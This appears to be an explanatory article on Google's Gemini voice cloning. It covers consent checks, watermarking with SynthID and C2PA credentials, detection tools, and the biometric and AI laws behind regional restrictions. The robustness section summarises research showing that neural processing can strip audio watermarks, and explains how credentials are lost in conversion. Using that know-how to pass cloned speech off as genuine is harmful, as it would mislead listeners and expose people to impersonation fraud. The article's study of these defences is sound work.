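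In the demonstration, a language model writes two new sentences for each speaker. One states consent and names the cloning model. The other is about an everyday subject, such as food or the weather, and adds a wider range of vowels and consonants. The speaker reads both aloud, and speech recognition software compares the words with the text. The cloning model runs only if they match. Because the sentences are new each time, a thief can't reuse a recording from an earlier session. Because the consent sentence names the model, the recording is also poor evidence of consent to a different one.

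Hugging Face uses the consent recording as the voice sample that the model copies. Because there is only one recording, nobody can combine one person's voice with another person's consent. This removes the need for speaker verification and avoids its false rejections. Google could do something similar, since thirty seconds of speech is about 75 words, enough for a 20-word consent sentence and 55 words of varied text.

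The drawback is that developers couldn't use existing recordings. An audiobook publisher with hours of clean studio sound would have to clone from whatever the narrator recorded that day. Hugging Face also describes a variant in which the speaker agrees to the use of separate uploaded files. The software would then again have to check that the voice in those files belongs to the person who gave consent, which the demonstration doesn't do. Hugging Face suggests comparing speaker embeddings as a later improvement.

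One-time phrases would be awkward for voice keys because the keys are renewed weekly. Google could avoid this by letting one consent cover later renewals for the same project, and could set an end date at the same time.

A new phrase doesn't keep out synthetic speech, because a TTS system can read any text. Hugging Face acknowledges this and recommends accepting audio only from a live microphone. Runway, which makes AI video tools, has the speaker record its verification task in its web app.

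Google could do this easily in AI Studio, where it controls the web page. It would be harder through the API, because the newsletter company's server sends Google finished recordings, and Google can't tell whether they came straight from a microphone or from a saved file. To control the recording, Google would have to send each writer to a page that Google runs, as an online shop sends customers to their bank's page to approve a card payment. Developers would probably dislike the interruption, but the page would let Google tell the writer directly which company wanted their voice, and perhaps give them a link for withdrawing consent later.

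A microphone can pick up a loudspeaker as well as a person, so liveness tests try to establish that someone is speaking live. Some look for acoustic traces, such as the bursts of breath that reach a nearby microphone when someone says a "p". Others require the speaker to answer an unexpected question within a few seconds, or add video. Each has its own false acceptances and false rejections, and tests that rely on quick answers are harder for people who stammer or are using their second language.

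A one-time phrase seems the most worthwhile of these measures for a service like Google's, because it adds a few seconds to the recording, needs no new hardware, and almost completely prevents the reuse of old consent recordings. Liveness tests and detectors address the more serious threat from synthetic speech, but Google would have to keep updating them. None of these measures would reveal that an employer was standing next to the speaker.

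### Rightful users who can't record consent

In its announcement, Google offers custom voices to some people who can't pass its consent check. Willison (2026), in *Gemini 3.8 TTS Playground*, quotes Google as offering voices made from a sample of the user's own voice or "a voice you have the rights to use". The check requires a recording of the voice's owner speaking, which someone who acquired the rights through a contract, a licence or an inheritance may be unable to supply.

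A company can also have a valid consent recording without the right to use the voice for a particular purpose, as in the mattress advertisement.

People who have lost their speech perhaps have the strongest claim to a clone of anyone the rule may shut out. Hugging Face names them among the main beneficiaries of voice cloning, since it lets them communicate in their own voice again. Someone who lost their voice to throat surgery may have years of home videos to clone it from, but can't record a consent statement. Someone with motor neurone disease may still be able to speak, but with slurring that makes the consent recording a poor match for a reference from five years earlier, so the speaker check could refuse them.

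A person who learns that they are likely to lose their speech can make both recordings straight away and create a stored voice. Each use restarts the one-year limit, so a voice that its owner speaks through every day shouldn't expire. But if the owner spent a year in hospital without using the voice, Google would delete it. An owner who could no longer speak could replace it only if Google accepted the old consent recording, which a strict one-time phrase would prevent. The system should have an exception for people who have already consented, or a way to extend a voice without using it.

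Estates have a similar problem. Resemble AI, a voice cloning company, says in its licensing guide that commercial use of a recreated voice may require permission from the person or their estate. So an actor's heirs might hold the right to license the voice for a documentary and still fail Google's check, unless the actor recorded the consent sentence while alive. If the actor did record it, a company that has the recording could go on using the voice, or create it again, without asking the heirs, because the recording doesn't expire when the speaker dies.

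Google could serve both groups by having staff review other evidence of consent, such as a signed statement, medical records or proof of an executor's authority. People can forge documents, and reviewing them takes far longer than comparing two embeddings. But there would be few such requests compared with ordinary use, and a few days' delay is a small drawback for someone who would otherwise have no voice. The developer guide doesn't describe such a review process.

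In an October 2026 thread on Google's developer forum, a user asked whether a licensed synthetic TTS voice could serve as reference audio for voice replication. A company that has used one voice in its adverts for years might want this so it can keep the voice after moving to Gemini. An earlier forum post, *Clarification on Voice Cloning and Licensing for Chirp3 / TTS Voices*, raised a similar question about making a custom voice from the output of Google's prebuilt voices.

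The consent rule depends on every voice having an owner who can speak. If a synthetic voice was made from an actor's recordings, the actor could read the consent sentence, provided the company can find them and the licensed voice still sounds enough like theirs. A voice designed from a written description has no original speaker, so only synthetic speech could match it, and a synthetic recording of the sentence wouldn't show that any person had consented.

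Google therefore can't accept these voices through the ordinary check without weakening it for everyone else. It can't tell from the audio alone whether a synthetic consent recording comes from a licence holder or imitates someone who never agreed, so it would have to check the licence. Until Google offers a way to do that, a company in this position can try to approximate its old voice with voice design, or stay with its existing supplier.

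## How cloned speech is marked as AI-generated

When the newsletter company publishes an issue in a writer's cloned voice, listeners may not be able to tell that a model produced it. Constantin reported that Google marks replicated voices with both its SynthID watermark and C2PA content credentials, which let software identify the audio as AI-generated. The watermark is part of the sound, and the credentials are data attached to the file. A growing number of jurisdictions, including the EU, require machine-readable marks on synthetic audio.

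### How the watermark gets into the sound

Google DeepMind, Google's AI research lab, developed the SynthID watermark. The fullest public description of the audio version is the lab's *SynthID*, which dates from when the watermark was first used on AI-generated music. Software converts the sound wave into a spectrogram, a grid showing how strong each frequency is at each moment. It adds the watermark to the grid and then converts the grid back into a sound wave. The last step uses properties of the audio to keep the watermark inaudible. Google DeepMind doesn't name these properties, but one is probably masking, in which a loud sound hides quieter ones close to it in pitch and time. Masking allows a watermark to be stronger under a vowel than in a pause.

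A simpler, older scheme shows how software can find a signal that people can't hear. Suppose that x₁ to xₙ are the measurements that make up a clip, and w₁ to wₙ are a secret pattern of +1s and −1s. The generator adds a faint copy of the pattern to the sound:

yᵢ = xᵢ + αwᵢ.

The detector knows the pattern, multiplies each measurement by the matching entry and takes the average:

s = (y₁w₁ + … + yₙwₙ) / n.

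Every measurement adds α to the sum because wᵢ² is always 1. The speech is unrelated to the pattern, so its contributions mostly cancel out, leaving a remainder with a typical size of σ/√n per measurement, where σ is the typical size of a measurement. The mark therefore stands out from the speech by α√n/σ standard deviations.

If α is 1% of σ, ten seconds of audio at 24,000 measurements per second gives a score of 4.9 standard deviations, while one second gives 1.5. The same faint mark is therefore easier to find in a long clip than in a short one. These numbers illustrate the principle but don't estimate Google's performance, because SynthID's detector is a trained neural network and neighbouring measurements in real speech resemble each other.

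### Missed marks and false alarms

The detector reports a watermark when its score exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of three standard deviations, the detector in the example would wrongly flag about 0.13% of unmarked clips and miss about 3% of marked ten-second clips. Raising the threshold to four would reduce false alarms to 0.003% but increase misses to 18%. Google doesn't give a threshold or error rates for SynthID audio in its public descriptions.

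Many watermarks hide a short string of bits, and the detector counts how many it can recover. *Efficient Speech Watermarking for Speech Synthesis via Progressive Knowledge Distillation* (2025) tested an 8-bit code on 1,000 synthetic clips of one to two seconds each. The detector reported a watermark if at least seven bits matched. Random bits would pass that test 9 times in 256, or 3.5% of the time. A longer code would make accidental matches rarer, but it is harder to hide robustly in the same amount of sound. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) gives this as a reason to keep the hidden message as short as possible.

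The detector also has to find where the mark begins, because people cut clips at arbitrary points. WavMark, a watermark from academic research, hides 32 bits in each second of audio, and its detector tries a new starting point every 0.05 seconds. A ten-second clip has 181 starting points and an hour-long recording has 71,981. Each starting point is another chance of a false alarm, so a threshold that works for the clip may be far too lenient for the recording.

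SynthID's detector also scans a recording at different points, so it can flag just part of it. In Google's video example, Gemini reports a watermark in the audio between 10 and 20 seconds. This could expose a cloned sentence inserted into a genuine interview, although a short sentence contains little audio for the detector to analyze.

### What a content credential contains

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains the standard for content credentials. The software that makes a file also writes a manifest, a list of statements about the file, such as which program created it and whether AI was involved. It adds a hash of the audio to the manifest. The hash is a short number that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the sound data. The company then signs the manifest with a secret key and attaches a certificate containing its name and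 the matching public key.

Software that reads the credential computes the hash again and compares it with the one in the manifest. It also uses the public key to check the signature and confirms that a trusted authority issued the certificate. If all three checks pass, the user knows which company signed the statements and that nobody has changed the audio since. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* explains that the Gemini app then names the signer, for example with "Info by Google LLC".

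A valid signature shows who made the manifest's statements, but not whether they are true. For a cloned voice, the most useful statement would be that the voice is a copy of a real person's and that Google checked a consent recording. Google's developer guide doesn't list which statements Google includes. If the manifest records only that Google's AI made the clip, a listener learns little more from it than from SynthID, which is in all Gemini speech and so can't be used to distinguish a writer's cloned voice from the prebuilt voice Kore.

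Credentials and watermarks fail in different ways. If the company's software converts the newsletter to MP3 and discards the metadata, the new file has no credential. The same happens if someone plays the newsletter through a loudspeaker and records it on a phone. If an editor cuts a sentence but leaves the old manifest in place, the hash no longer matches and the credential becomes invalid. Editing software that supports the standard can avoid this by adding a new signed entry to the file's history.

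Google's checker may reject a credential that no one has tampered with if it predates version 2.2 of the standard, comes from a product outside C2PA's approved list, or contains an error caused by a software bug.

A watermark usually weakens gradually as the audio is compressed, re-recorded or mixed with noise, and detection depends on how much of it remains. A detector can also mistakenly find a watermark in audio that never had one, whereas a credential containing false information would normally pass verification only if the signing key was stolen or the signer was dishonest.

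The two methods can also work together. ElevenLabs, a voice cloning company, adopted SynthID in June 2026 (Sood, 2026, *As AI voices get harder to spot, ElevenLabs adopts Google's SynthID*). Fletcher writes in *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID* that each ElevenLabs file gets its own pattern and that the company hopes to use SynthID to reattach lost credentials. A checker would read the pattern, look it up in a database and retrieve the original manifest. Google hasn't announced this for cloned Gemini voices, and the Gemini app can't currently read credentials stored outside the file.

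### What robustness studies have found

Google DeepMind says SynthID is robust to added noise, MP3 compression and changes of speed. Fletcher reports that it also had a high detection rate and few false alarms in ElevenLabs' own benchmarks. Neither source gives figures, and the published numbers come from studies of other watermarks.

*Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) compares DeltaMark, which it introduces, with two earlier audio watermarking systems, AudioSeal and WavMark. The researchers distorted marked and unmarked audio in the same ways and counted how often each detector reported a watermark. A range in the table covers two kinds of noise or filtering.

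| Distortion | DeltaMark detected | AudioSeal detected | WavMark detected | DeltaMark false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.1% |
| Added noise | 99.3–99.7% | 48.3–52.0% | 6.6–33.9% | 3.4–15.1% |
| Lower volume | 99.9% | 87.1% | 99.8% | 3.3% |
| Filtering | 95.4–100% | 76.1–99.5% | 88.1–100% | 0.2–2.6% |

AudioSeal and WavMark had no false alarms in any of these tests, meaning they never flagged genuine recordings as AI-generated. DeltaMark's detection in noise was near-perfect, but its false alarm rate reached 15.1% with one kind of noise.

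Detecting a mark is also easier than reading the message in it. With one kind of filtering, the researchers detected AudioSeal in 99.5% of clips but recovered the full message from only 3.0%. This may partly explain why *P2Mark* (2025), which measured how well three watermarks' messages survived, reports poor results for all of them under similar filtering. Losing the message would matter a great deal for retrieving a lost credential, though it may not matter for a tool that only has to report whether Google's AI made a clip.

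Harsher processing makes watermarks harder to detect. *Deep Audio Watermarks are Shallow* (2025) reports that two classes of neural-network processing reduced detection to near zero for every watermark tested, with little loss of sound quality. The researchers didn't need to know how a watermark worked to remove it.

Adding a watermark while the model generates speech seems to help the watermark survive later processing. *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026) tested watermarks on synthetic speech that was encoded and rebuilt eight times, with detectors set to give at most 1% false alarms. The paper's own watermark, applied during generation, survived in 84.7% of clips from one TTS model and 99.8% from another. Watermarks added to finished audio survived in at most 32.4% of clips. A method borrowed from text watermarking did worse still, at 9.2% and 6.2%, even though it also works during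 generation, so timing alone doesn't explain the improvement.

Commercial systems can do better than some of these results suggest. *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption* (2025) includes a test of the detector that ElevenLabs used before it adopted SynthID. The test covered 18 kinds of distortion, with ten clips for each kind at each level of severity. Eleven kinds never defeated the detector. Most of the other seven defeated it mainly when the audio had become noticeably worse, but one defeated it at every level. Ten clips is a small sample, but the results are encouraging for clips shared in ordinary ways, and less so for clips deliberately altered to avoid detection.

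None of these tests included SynthID, and there appears to be no public test of its audio watermark that reports error rates. Google DeepMind says it adds the watermark to a finished sound wave, the general approach that did badly in the harsher tests. That is a reason for caution, but SynthID could be considerably stronger than the research systems, and Google may have changed the method for speech.

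Google DeepMind (2024) acknowledged that SynthID isn't designed to directly stop motivated adversaries. However, Google can keep improving the detector, according to the marketing news site PPC Land, although the part that adds the mark has to stay compatible with content already released. PPC Land's explanation mainly concerns images. If it also applies to audio, a later version of the detector might identify clips that the current one misses.

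### Raw audio and telephone formats

The API offers four output formats, and not all of them can hold a credential. Google doesn't mention SynthID or C2PA in its guide to these formats, so the table below is an inference from how each format works.

| Format | What it contains | Room for a credential in the file |
|---|---|---|
| WAV | A header and audio data in labelled blocks | Yes, in an extra block |
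| L16 | Audio measurements only | No |
| Mu-law | Audio in 8-bit telephone code | None if sent without a header |
| A-law | Audio in 8-bit telephone code | None if sent without a header |

L16 is the default format for streaming, so a developer could lose the credential just by streaming the audio. Google could supply a separate manifest with the response or store one on its servers, but it doesn't describe either in the guide. Without something like that, replicated voices will lack the promised credentials in some formats.

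The 44-byte header of a WAV file has room only for the basic description of the audio, so a credential inside the file would have to come after the sound. Google suggests joining clips by removing their headers. Software that removed only the headers would play a 10,000-byte credential at the end of a clip as about a fifth of a second of noise.

Google may add credentials only to some downloads, or the advice on joining clips may leave out a step. A developer could find out which in a few minutes by creating a cloned clip through the API and opening it in a C2PA reader. In either case, joining clips as advised wouldn't preserve a valid credential for the whole conversation.

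SynthID doesn't need a header, so it can be present in all four formats, but telephone audio is still a difficult case. Phone systems that use mu-law or A-law normally take 8,000 measurements per second, a third of Gemini's default, which removes all frequencies above 4,000 Hz and any part of the watermark in that range. This loss is probably a bigger problem than the noise added when the 8-bit code rounds each measurement. That noise is usually modest because the code uses finer steps for quiet sounds than for loud ones.

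In the earlier example, keeping only a third of the measurements would reduce the score for a ten-second clip from 4.9 standard deviations to 2.8. With the threshold at three, the detector would miss 57% of marked clips instead of 3%. It would need 30 seconds of telephone audio to get back to 3%. A watermark concentrated in the lower frequencies would lose much less, and Google may have designed SynthID that way.

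Researchers have tested other watermarks on telephone audio. *Ultrasound Watermark* (2026) evaluates one with several call codecs, including G.711, the standard that defines mu-law and A-law. The watermark remained effective with higher-fidelity codecs, but aggressive compression weakened it substantially. *CallShield* (2026) describes a 16-bit watermark for authenticating callers. Even with the watermark at its weakest setting, the researchers recovered more than 91% of the bits under several distortions that affected 80% of the signal. But they concluded that a watermark alone isn't enough for secure communication.

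There appears to be no equivalent public test of SynthID, but anyone with API access could run a small one by generating 60 clips in mu-law at 8,000 samples per second, converting them to WAV and submitting them to Google's detector. If it found the mark in all 60, the miss rate for similar clips would probably be below 5%. A real call would be a harder test because packet loss, noise suppression and a second codec can also alter the sound.

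### Who can check a clip

Until recently, most people could check audio for SynthID only through a particular company's own products. In May 2025, Google opened an early version of a separate website, SynthID Detector, to selected testers (Kohli, *SynthID Detector*). The site became available to everyone on 7 October 2026 (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). Users sign in with a Google, OpenAI or Apple account and upload a file. The site accepts MP3, WAV and FLAC audio (Ishii, 2026, *AI生成コンテンツ識別ツール「SynthID Detector（synthid.com）」一般公開*), so someone with a raw telephone file would have to convert it first.

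The Gemini app, Search and Chrome also check for SynthID, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*. OpenAI and ElevenLabs have checkers for their own output.

| Tool | Whose audio it recognises | Marks it checks |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID Detector | Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, with Apple to follow | SynthID |
| Gemini app | Google for SynthID; any compatible signer for credentials | SynthID and C2PA |
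| Google Search and Chrome | Google | SynthID |
| OpenAI's checker | OpenAI | SynthID and C2PA |
| ElevenLabs Audio Detector | ElevenLabs | SynthID, plus a classifier for AI speech |

SynthID Detector is the obvious place to start with a suspected Gemini clone. The Gemini app is also worth trying if the original file is available and might still have its credential. The app can read credentials on the web and on Android, with iOS to follow. It accepts audio files of up to 100 MB and less than an hour long, but a WAV file at Gemini's default quality reaches the size limit after about 35 minutes. Google also limits users to about ten audio checks in 24 hours, which is enough for a family checking a suspicious voicemail but too few for a newsroom with hundreds of clips.

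The choice of tool matters because some checkers can't read every SynthID mark. ElevenLabs' *How can I check whether a piece of audio was generated* says that Gemini, Search and Chrome can't yet detect ElevenLabs' SynthID marks. Someone who receives an unexplained recording usually doesn't know which company's model made it. *VoxWatermark* (2026) notes a similar gap in research, where existing benchmarks rarely compare detectors when the watermarking method is unknown.

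A positive SynthID result is strong evidence that Google's AI made or edited at least part of the clip. It isn't evidence of fraud, since the newsletter company's legitimate recordings would give the same result. A negative result is much weaker evidence that Google's AI wasn't involved. Google tells users that an image or video without a detected SynthID mark wasn't made with its AI, but acknowledges that the mark can become undetectable after many alterations. The same caution should apply to audio.

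Suppose 30 of 100 suspicious recordings are genuine, ten come from Gemini and 60 come from tools that don't use SynthID. A detector that flags nine of the ten Gemini clips and nothing else leaves 91 recordings unflagged, of which 61 are synthetic. Someone who took "no watermark found" to mean "a real person" would misjudge about two thirds of those 91.

None of the tools in the table can check a phone call in progress, because each works on an uploaded file. Someone could save a voicemail and check it before calling back. They could also record a live call, where the law allows, but they might already have sent money before they could upload the recording. To warn someone during a call, a phone or network would need access to the call's audio and a suitable detector, and the detector would need enough speech to analyze before the caller asked for money.

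## Where cloning is unavailable and which laws apply

Actu Alt Plus' *Clonage de voix chez Google* (2026) reports that voice replication in Google's AI Studio was unavailable at launch in Illinois, Texas, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, India and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Keverenge lists most of the same places, and Loupia also reported that Google had left Europe out.

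The block covers only voice replication. A newsletter company in Paris can still use the 30 preset voices, the larger library and voice design, but it can't copy its own writers' voices in AI Studio. Google gave no reason for the block, according to Actu Alt Plus.

### Whether the block covers the API

The reports concern AI Studio, but developers can also create replicated voices through the API. Neither Google's developer guide, which describes both routes, nor its API release notes, which list the new feature as voice replication "with consent verification", mention a regional limit.

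Google may block API requests from the same places without documenting it on either page. That would make sense if the restriction is for legal reasons, because the API creates the same voice from the same recordings. Or the API may be available there. A developer in Paris could check by trying to clone their own voice through it.

A user's location is harder to check through the API than in AI Studio. AI Studio can estimate it from the user's internet connection, but an API request comes from a server, which a Paris company can rent in Virginia. Google could use the customer's billing address instead. Neither method shows where the person whose voice is cloned lives, which often matters more legally. If a company in Ohio cloned the voice of a writer in Chicago, the Illinois statute might well protect that writer.

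The list may also have changed by December 2026. As of 13 October, Google's release notes had no further entry on replication, but Google could open the feature in another country without adding an entry.

### The laws that could explain the list

The most likely explanation is biometric privacy law, which restricts the use of body measurements that can identify people, though Google hasn't confirmed this. The inference is supported by a 2018 case in which Google also kept people in Illinois and Texas from using a Google Arts & Culture feature that matched selfies with faces in paintings.

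**Illinois** passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008. The Act covers voiceprints along with fingerprints, iris scans and scans of the face or hand. Before collecting any of these, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and must obtain a written release. It must also publish a retention schedule and destroy the data once the original purpose has been met or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first.

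Private lawsuits make the Act unusually expensive to break. A person can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that plaintiffs don't have to show any harm beyond the violation itself. Google agreed in 2022 to pay $100 million to settle a class action under the Act over how Google Photos groups faces.

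The risk used to be even greater. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the same court held that each fingerprint scan could be a separate violation. Suppose that all 5,000 writers in the newsletter app lived in Illinois, that none had signed a valid release, and that each weekly voice key counted as a new collection. The 265,000 keys created in a year would then have exposed the company to $265 million in damages, even at the lower rate. Illinois changed the law in August 2024 to allow only one recovery for repeated collection from one person by the same method, so the company would now face $5 million.

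**Texas** has a similar law from 2009, which also explicitly covers voiceprints. A company must inform people and get their consent before capturing a voiceprint for a commercial purpose, but the consent doesn't have to be written. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation. The attorney general sued Google in 2022, alleging that it had collected voiceprints and face measurements through products including Google Assistant and Google Photos. In May 2025, Google agreed to pay $1.375 billion, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle that case and others about location tracking and private browsing.

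Texas may be on the list more because of the settlement than because of the current statute. Since 1 January 2026, Texas has exempted the processing and storage of biometric identifiers involved in developing or offering AI systems, unless somebody uses the system to uniquely identify a specific individual. Generating audio of a newsletter in its writer's voice doesn't identify anyone, so the exemption may well cover it. But Google has just paid more than a billion dollars to settle, and might still prefer not to test the exemption in court.

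**The EEA and the UK** apply two versions of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Both treat biometric data used to uniquely identify a person as a special category, which companies may not process unless an exception applies. The obvious exception is the person's explicit consent. Fines under the EU version can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

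Regulators have applied these rules to voice data. The British tax authority, HMRC, enrolled about seven million callers in a system that recognised them by voice. The UK's data protection regulator found in 2019 that HMRC hadn't given callers enough information or a proper chance to refuse. HMRC had to delete about five million of the voiceprints.

**Switzerland's** revised data protection act, in force since September 2023, treats biometric data as sensitive if it uniquely identifies a person. Fines of up to 250,000 francs fall mainly on the individual responsible rather than the company. But Switzerland may be on the list mostly because of its neighbours. Google's Gemini API terms already group it with the EEA and the UK, and require companies with users in any of these places to use the paid service.

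**India** fits the biometric explanation least well. Its Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 has no special category for biometric data. The rules India published in November 2025 gave companies 18 months to prepare for the main duties, so those duties take effect well after Google's launch.

Other Indian law seems more relevant. In a 2024 case concerning the singer Arijit Singh, the Bombay High Court found that offering AI tools that turn any voice into a celebrity's without permission violated the celebrity's personality rights. Since February 2026, India has also required services that create realistic synthetic media to label it, which for audio means a spoken notice at the start. Developers might not want a voice agent to begin every sentence with that notice. The labeling rule would affect convincing copies of real people more clearly than a preset voice such as Kore, which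 could explain why Google blocked only replication.

### What counts as a voiceprint

The Illinois Act lists voiceprints but doesn't define them. Courts generally distinguish a voiceprint, which is made by measuring a voice, from a plain recording such as a voicemail. Decisions about faces give some idea of how courts apply this distinction. In *Rivera v. Google* (2017), a federal judge in Chicago refused to dismiss claims over face templates that Google had made from photographs, even though the Act excludes photographs themselves. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the Act doesn't cover face measurements that the company can't use to identify anyone.

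On that reasoning, a speaker embedding is the clearest example of a voiceprint in Google's process. If the consent check works in the usual way, it produces an embedding for each recording. The check may create more legal risk than the cloning, because a service that copied voices without checking who was speaking might never compute anything designed to tell people apart.

The check also requires Google to measure a voice before it can refuse a request, even when an impostor has submitted someone else's voice. Better paperwork can't solve this problem. In the earlier example of 10,000 impostor attempts, Google would measure the voice of someone who hadn't agreed every time, including in the 9,900 attempts it refused. It could delete the embeddings within seconds, but the Illinois Act regulates collection as well as storage.

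Google could argue that the embeddings don't identify anyone, because it compares two unnamed recordings and never looks up a name. *Zellmer* gives that argument some support. The argument is weaker in Europe, where the definition of biometric data includes data that "confirm" a person's identity. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, has also advised that a shop whose cameras use face templates to recognise returning customers needs an exception to the ban, even if it doesn't know their names.

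Whether a stored voice is a voiceprint depends on what Google keeps. An embedding is probably a voiceprint under Illinois law. Audio tokens are closer to a recording, but anyone who has them could compute an embedding from them. Washington State's My Health My Data Act explicitly covers voice recordings from which someone could extract an identifying template, but the Illinois Act has no such wording.

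Under the GDPR, whether a stored voice is special-category data also depends on what it is used for. A voice used only to read newsletters may not qualify, because nobody is using it to recognise the writer. It is still personal data, so the writer keeps the ordinary rights to see it, object to its use and, in many cases, have it erased.

A voice key raises the same questions, along with the question of who holds the data. If the key contains the voice data, the newsletter company possesses that data even if only Google can decrypt it, and the company might need its own retention schedule in Illinois. Google would still handle the data each time the company sent the key. If the key is only a pointer, Google holds the data for the key's seven-day life. Using keys instead of stored voices would reduce how long Google keeps the data, but these laws would still apply to both companies.

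Google's retention rule for stored voices could also conflict with the Illinois Act. Google's one-year retention period restarts whenever the developer uses the voice, but the three-year limit in Illinois runs from the *speaker's* last interaction. If a writer left the newsletter on 1 March 2027 and the company kept using their voice, it could stay stored indefinitely under Google's rule. If the voice is a voiceprint, the company would have to destroy it by 1 March 2030 at the latest, and probably much sooner, because its original purpose arguably ended when the writer left.

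### Whether a spoken consent would be enough

A recording shows that someone said the consent sentence, but most of these laws also require the company to give people certain information first. The table assumes that Gemini's sentence resembles the one in Google Cloud's older product.

| Law | Form of consent | What the sentence alone would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Written notice and a written release | The notice, including how long the company will keep the data |
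| Texas | Notice before capture, then consent in any form | Notice that the company is capturing a voiceprint |
| EU and UK GDPR | Explicit, informed, freely given and as easy to withdraw as to give | The developer's name, the uses of the voice and a way to withdraw |
| Switzerland | Express, where a company relies on consent for sensitive data | Enough information about the uses |
| India, once the main duties apply | A clear affirmative act after an itemised notice | The notice, with the option of reading it in any of 22 Indian languages |

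Illinois has stricter writing requirements than Texas, but a spoken sentence might still count as a signature there. The 2024 amendment allows electronic signatures and defines them to include an "electronic sound" that a person attaches to a record with the intent to sign it, so someone could read the notice on a screen and sign by speaking. The notice would still have to be in writing, because the signature must be attached to a record.

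European regulators also accept that explicit consent can be oral, and a recording solves the usual problem of proving it. Withdrawal is harder to handle, because a writer in Lyon who changes their mind must be able to stop the use of their voice as easily as they read the consent sentence. The newsletter company would have to provide a way to do this and then get the voice deleted. An employer who had call centre staff record the sentence would also struggle to show that the staff consented freely.

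Google could still offer a lawful service by requiring developers to show each speaker a standard notice, or by hosting the notice on its own recording page, which would also strengthen the consent check. The effort may not be worthwhile for a new feature, particularly when a mistake in the wording would affect every speaker.

### Places with similar laws that aren't on the list

If biometric law alone determined the list, it should include several other places.

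| Place | On the reported list | Rule for voiceprints | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Yes | Written notice and release | Individuals, with fixed damages |
| Texas | Yes | Notice and consent | Attorney general |
| Washington | No | Consent, unless the data are needed for a service the person requested | Attorney general, and individuals who lost money or property |
| Colorado | No | Consent and a written retention policy | Attorney general and district attorneys |
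| Quebec | No | Express consent, and notice to the regulator before using biometrics to verify identity | Regulator and individuals |
| Brazil | No | Specific and prominent consent, or another legal ground | Regulator and individuals |

Washington's absence is the easiest to explain. People there can sue, but they have to show a loss, which is difficult if their only complaint is that a company measured their voice. Colorado's rules took effect only in July 2025, and people can't sue under them.

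Quebec is a stronger counterexample. A company there must tell the regulator before it uses biometrics to confirm someone's identity, and offer another method to anyone who refuses. A court can award at least 1,000 Canadian dollars in punitive damages for an intentional or grossly negligent breach of a person's privacy rights. Google's consent check seems to fit those rules about as badly as it fits the Illinois Act, yet no report lists Quebec as a place where cloning is unavailable.

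Google Cloud's Chirp 3 product is further evidence that European law doesn't rule out cloning. According to Google's *Cloud TTS release notes*, it has been able to generate voice cloning keys in the EU since October 2025. The notes describe where the processing happens, so they don't prove that European companies can use the feature. But Google would have little reason to offer EU processing if no customer with European data could use it.

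Google restricts Chirp 3 cloning to customers it has approved, whereas nearly anyone with a Google account can open AI Studio. Google can ask approved customers to prove that they have proper consent forms and can set out each company's responsibilities in a contract, which would be hard to do with thousands of AI Studio users. The exclusions may therefore reflect how Google sells Gemini cloning as much as what the law forbids. Actu Alt Plus reports that the new models will come to Google's enterprise API later. If cloning is available there in the excluded countries, that would support this explanation.

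The biometric explanation still fits Illinois well, fits Texas given the settlement, and is plausible for Europe. Google seems to have listed the places where it had the most to lose, and on that basis it could reasonably have left out Quebec or Brazil.

### The EU AI Act's rules on synthetic audio

The EU's AI Act has separate duties for synthetic media. Actu Alt Plus notes that the Act's transparency rules became applicable on 2 August 2026, less than two months before the launch, but that nothing in writing links them to the exclusion. They would be a poor explanation for it, because the duty to mark synthetic audio also applies to preset voices, which Google still offers in the EEA. The exclusion also covers the UK and Switzerland, which are not bound by the Act as EU members are.

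Article 50 of the Act gives different duties to the provider of an AI system and the company that uses it, which the Act calls the deployer. Google, as the provider, must give synthetic audio a machine-readable mark and make sure that software can detect it as AI-generated. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to give systems on the market before 2 August until 2 December to comply. Google released the 3.8 models in September, so the extension wouldn't apply to them, and it has now ended.

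SynthID and C2PA credentials look like a reasonable way for Google to meet this duty. The European Commission's first draft of a voluntary code on marking, published in December 2025, called for several kinds of mark because no single technique is good enough. Raw audio streams might fall short of that standard, since they may carry only the watermark.

The newsletter company, as the deployer, must disclose when its content is a deepfake. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated audio, images or video that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. An issue read in a writer's cloned voice probably qualifies, even though the writer agreed to it, because the definition has no exception for consent. Listeners must get clear notice by the time they first hear the audio, for example in a sentence at the start, so an inaudible watermark wouldn't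 be enough.

Works that are obviously artistic, satirical or fictional have a lighter disclosure duty. The maker of an audio drama still has to disclose the cloned voice, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the performance, perhaps in the programme notes.

These duties can apply to companies outside Europe if people in the EU use the output. For example, a newsletter company in California could clone its writers' voices where Google allows it, then have to notify its subscribers in Paris. For a large company, the maximum fine for breaking the transparency rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

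### Voice-likeness laws in the United States

Biometric laws regulate the measurement of a voice, while a separate group of US laws regulates the use of a recognisable voice, whatever data the copy came from. The second group could protect a writer even if a company used voice design to imitate their voice without a recording.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, is the best known of these laws. It protects any sound that people can readily identify as a particular person's voice, whether real or simulated. Someone who knowingly publishes an unauthorised imitation can be liable, as can a company that offers a tool whose primary purpose or function is to produce people's voices or likenesses without permission. Google's consent check should help it argue that Gemini isn't such a tool, which may be why Tennessee isn't on the list of places where cloning is unavailable.

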